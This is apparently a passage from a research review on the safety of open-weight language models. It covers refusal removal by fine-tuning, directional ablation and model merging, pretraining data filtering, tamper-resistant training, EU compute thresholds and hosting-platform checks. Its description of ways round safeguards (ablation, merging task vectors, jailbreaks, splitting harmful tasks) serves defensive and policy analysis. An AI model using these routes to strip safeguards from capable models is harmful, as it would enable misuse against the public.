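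OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that even the modified model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI then released the weights.

The decision looks reasonable on this evidence, though the study probably underestimates the worst case somewhat. The training sets were small, the software around the model was simple, and the team tried neither model merging nor restoring the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. A merge can draw on training that other people have paid for, so an attacker's own budget doesn't strictly limit the result. In practice, the merges that beat both parents have gained only a few points, so a test this aggressive probably covers most of them.

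The result is also weak evidence about newer models. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued at the same pace.

### What other developers have reported

Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten language model families released in 2025, the most downloaded from each of ten organisations as of mid-October. Only OpenAI reported tests on altered weights. Six of the ten developers mentioned removing unsafe training data, though some meant data used after pretraining. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, releasing the model in stages or ways of tracing models derived from it. A developer may do these things without reporting them, but then outsiders can't judge the results.

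Tse and colleagues have since written a framework for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. They want developers to assess the most that anyone could get out of the weights, including by merging, pruning, quantising or editing them. Under their framework, a model qualifies for unrestricted release only if the risk is acceptable for its uncensored and maliciously fine-tuned versions as well as the original.

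Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Selected security partners tested it first, then more people got access, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is an improvement on GLM-4.5, one of the ten families in the earlier survey, whose documentation mentioned none of the safeguards. But Tse and colleagues don't say whether the evaluations included altered weights. Staging protects the public only if the developer is prepared to stop when the early tests go badly, because publishing the weights is irreversible.

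### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm that people could do with a release beyond what they could already do without it. If three equally capable models can already be downloaded, a fourth adds little, even if all four are dangerous. Wallace and colleagues relied partly on this argument. On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss. Hu and colleagues' "safety floor" is a similar argument about merges.

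The argument is sound for a single release but can fail over a series of releases. Suppose each new model scores 3 points higher on a test of dangerous skills than the best model already available. Each developer can call that a small addition, but after ten releases the score has risen by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

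The estimate of added risk also depends on which models are compared. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse, reasoning that attackers could get similar help from the real o3 through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. If o3's safeguards worked better than that, an open-weight model of similar ability would have added more risk than the comparison suggests. The comparison with other open-weight models probably had the opposite bias. OpenAI didn't give those models the same malicious training, so it may have overstated gpt-oss's lead.

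Tse and colleagues would base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models, with the lightest checks for models well below them. This is a sensible way to allocate limited effort, but it would be a poor safety rule by itself, because as the best models improve, a model can be well behind them and still be dangerous. Tse and colleagues also propose absolute limits, and would suspend the release of any model that crosses one.

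Their framework usefully divides attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations, and they point out that these groups don't act separately. An ordinary user doesn't need to know how to remove refusals if someone more skilled has already published a version of the model without them. So for refusal, the developer should plan for the most capable attacker willing to share the modified model.

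### The case for openness

Openly available weights have large benefits, including for safety. Arditi and colleagues needed access to the models' internals to find the refusal direction, and outside researchers must be able to alter weights to check a developer's claims about altered weights. Hospitals and companies can run an open-weight model on their own machines without sending private data elsewhere. Speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt a model to their needs. Security teams can use open models for defence, and competition is stronger when a few firms don't control all the capable models. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that such benefits may outweigh the added risk.

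Closed models can lose their safeguards too, because some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model. But unlike a developer who has released weights, these companies can watch for abuse and withdraw access.

Most of these benefits don't depend on the model refusing harmful requests, so people's ability to remove refusals doesn't by itself justify keeping every model closed. Losing refusals may matter little for a model that couldn't do serious harm even without them. The hard cases are models that could do serious harm, for which a developer needs a safeguard that still works after refusals are removed.

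### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

The best-supported safeguard of this kind is to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, since removing refusal adds no knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. A small classifier could then be used to select which flagged documents to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining set.

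The team tested the models on the biology questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so the team removed those that models could guess from the options alone. It also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version, and their general ability was unaffected.

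The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Earlier defences added after pretraining had failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's processing of harmful topics.

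In absolute terms, this isn't much protection. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics processors, and anyone who can run it for 10,000 steps can run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be the real obstacle, because making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how good an attacker's data would have to be.

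They didn't test gradient-free edits to the weights. Ablation, pruning and repeated layers should pose little threat, because a filtered model has no hidden knowledge for them to expose. Merging could be a greater threat. If one person fine-tunes a filtered model on the missing material and publishes the result, other people can add its task vector to their own versions of the model with very little compute. The protection would then depend on nobody sharing the first fine-tune.

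Filtering has other known weaknesses:

- A filtered model can use information that someone gives it. When the team put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it well. Circuit breaking helped here, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage. The team notes that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model's help much.
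- Filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. Removing toxic text from pretraining has sometimes made models easier to push into toxic replies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or compliance can develop without them.
- Some dangerous knowledge is hard to separate from useful knowledge. Casper and colleagues give the example of hacking and defending against hackers.

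Filtering out only part of the training data on a subject may not reduce what a model knows about it. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, and the model's biology scores were still what its general ability would predict. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model that hadn't had the same reduction, after training both to stop refusing. A model can presumably learn most of the same facts from the remaining half.

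Research from late 2026 suggests that filtering training data might work better and be harder to undo in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data hurt larger models more on virus-related tasks, and that restoring the lost ability took more resources in those models. These models process protein sequences, so the result may not apply to models that process text.

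In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered unwanted knowledge out of the pretraining data and also trained models against it during pretraining. They used ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as one trained only with filtering.

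Developers could also keep two versions of a model, a filtered one for the public and a fully capable one for trusted users. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests this for closed models, but it could also work for open weights if the developer published only the filtered version.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training is meant to get a similar result after pretraining, by making safeguards hard to remove or dangerous knowledge hard to recover. It would be much more convenient than filtering, since the developer wouldn't have to pretrain the model again to correct a mistake, but it doesn't work very well.

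Researchers who propose these methods often report that they withstand thousands of fine-tuning examples. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best methods last only a few hundred steps when other teams attack them. *TamperBench* also found that current defences of this kind largely fail. Methods that resist attack longer tend to damage the model's general ability, as TAR did.

Defences are particularly weak against gradient-free edits, so a developer shouldn't assume that a model that resists fine-tuning also resists ablation, which removes certain directions from the model's activations. Tse and colleagues cite a study in which either ablation or fine-tuning on just ten unrelated examples brought back knowledge that "unlearning" methods were supposed to have erased. Kuo and colleagues conclude that a defence remains vulnerable to such simple attacks as long as the harmful knowledge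 is still in the model, and that developers should test every defence against both fine-tuning and gradient-free attacks.

### European rules measure training compute

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Under the European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to affect society as a whole.

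The Commission uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, as an indicator of such a change. The modifier counts as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other model.

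Gradient-free edits fall far below this. Averaging two models with 8 billion weights each takes about three operations per weight, or 24 billion in total. The lower of the two fixed limits is about 3.3 × 10²² operations, more than a trillion times as many. Directional ablation needs more computing than averaging because it requires running the model on some prompts, but it is also far below the limit.

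The Commission reasons that a modification using this much compute will probably change the model significantly. That seems right, but a modification using little compute might do so too. Shi and colleagues' edits removed many of a very large model's refusals, which could well be a significant change in systemic risk if the original model was dangerous enough.

The law may therefore cover such an edit even though the edit doesn't meet the one-third threshold. That threshold is only indicative, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines aren't legally binding and that each case needs its own assessment. But the same FAQ describes the one-third rule as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider, so in practice a person who ablates a model has little reason to expect the Commission to contact them.

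The guidelines are less clear about merging. They explicitly count the compute used to train the combined weights towards the merged model's cumulative total. A model whose total exceeds 10²⁵ operations is presumed to match the capabilities of the most advanced models, and so to carry systemic risk. Suppose two models share a pretraining run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and each has had 0.1 × 10²⁴ of fine-tuning. The merged model's total is 6.2 × 10²⁴ if the shared run counts once, but 12.2 × 10²⁴, which is over the threshold, if it counts twice. The passage on merging doesn't specify which count is right, or whether the other parent's training counts as part of the "modification" when someone merges it into a model. If that training did count, including pretraining, someone could exceed the one-third limit just by averaging two models.

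Lowering the limit would do less for safety than it might appear. Providers of free, open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from most of the documentation duties, and their remaining duties mainly concern copyright and training data. Turning every hobbyist into a provider would create a lot of paperwork but require no refusal tests. Many hobbyists may be outside the rules anyway, which cover models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. The gap matters mostly for models with systemic risk, whose providers must assess and reduce that risk even if the model is open-source.

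For those models, the original developer seems to remain responsible under the rules for edits that take little compute. The Commission shifts duties to the modifier partly because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the risk. Ablation is foreseeable, so the Commission could reasonably expect a developer's risk assessment to cover it, though this is an inference from the Commission's reasoning.

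The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August. The Commission can also order a provider to recall a model, but recalling open weights would remove the official download and leave copies that people had already downloaded.

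China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, takes a different approach in its AI safety framework. According to Tse and colleagues, the framework calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and responsibilities of downloading a model, and specify prohibited uses. This at least addresses the communities where people share edited models. But Tse and colleagues also cite research showing that an original model's restrictions are often lost when people upload modified versions.

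### What model hosts could do

Under the Commission's guidelines, when a developer uploads a model to a third-party site, the developer is the provider, not the site. But hosts such as Hugging Face are the only organisations that see most edited models before the public downloads them.

The easiest improvement would be to record each model's ancestry automatically. Mergekit's web version already has the recipe when it uploads a merge, so the site could fill in the parents and their shares. For other uploads, the host would have to compare weights. Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping a whole platform with existing methods would take millions of comparisons, and they describe merged models as an unsolved case, which Bin Adil and Aamir's tool has since partly solved. Hidden markers in the weights are less promising, because quantisation, fine-tuning, merging and pruning can all make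 them undetectable.

Knowing a merge's parents wouldn't show whether it still refuses harmful requests. Hosts can't test every upload, but they could test the popular ones. Testing every merge that passed 1,000 downloads would have caught mistral-megamerge-dare-7b, which was less safe than any of its parents. The host should add up the downloads of a model's compressed copies toward that threshold and test the most popular copy separately, because rounding the weights can also change what a model refuses. The model card could then show the refusal and over-refusal rates next to the benchmark scores.

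Publishing a low refusal rate would help people who want a model that doesn't refuse. The extra harm is probably small because thousands of models already advertise this, while someone choosing a merge for a school or a clinic currently has no refusal rate to check.

Hosts could also check the identity of people who download the riskiest models. Tse and colleagues think platforms are the natural place for such checks once a developer has given up control of the weights. The checks would work best when a model first comes out, before other sites have copies.
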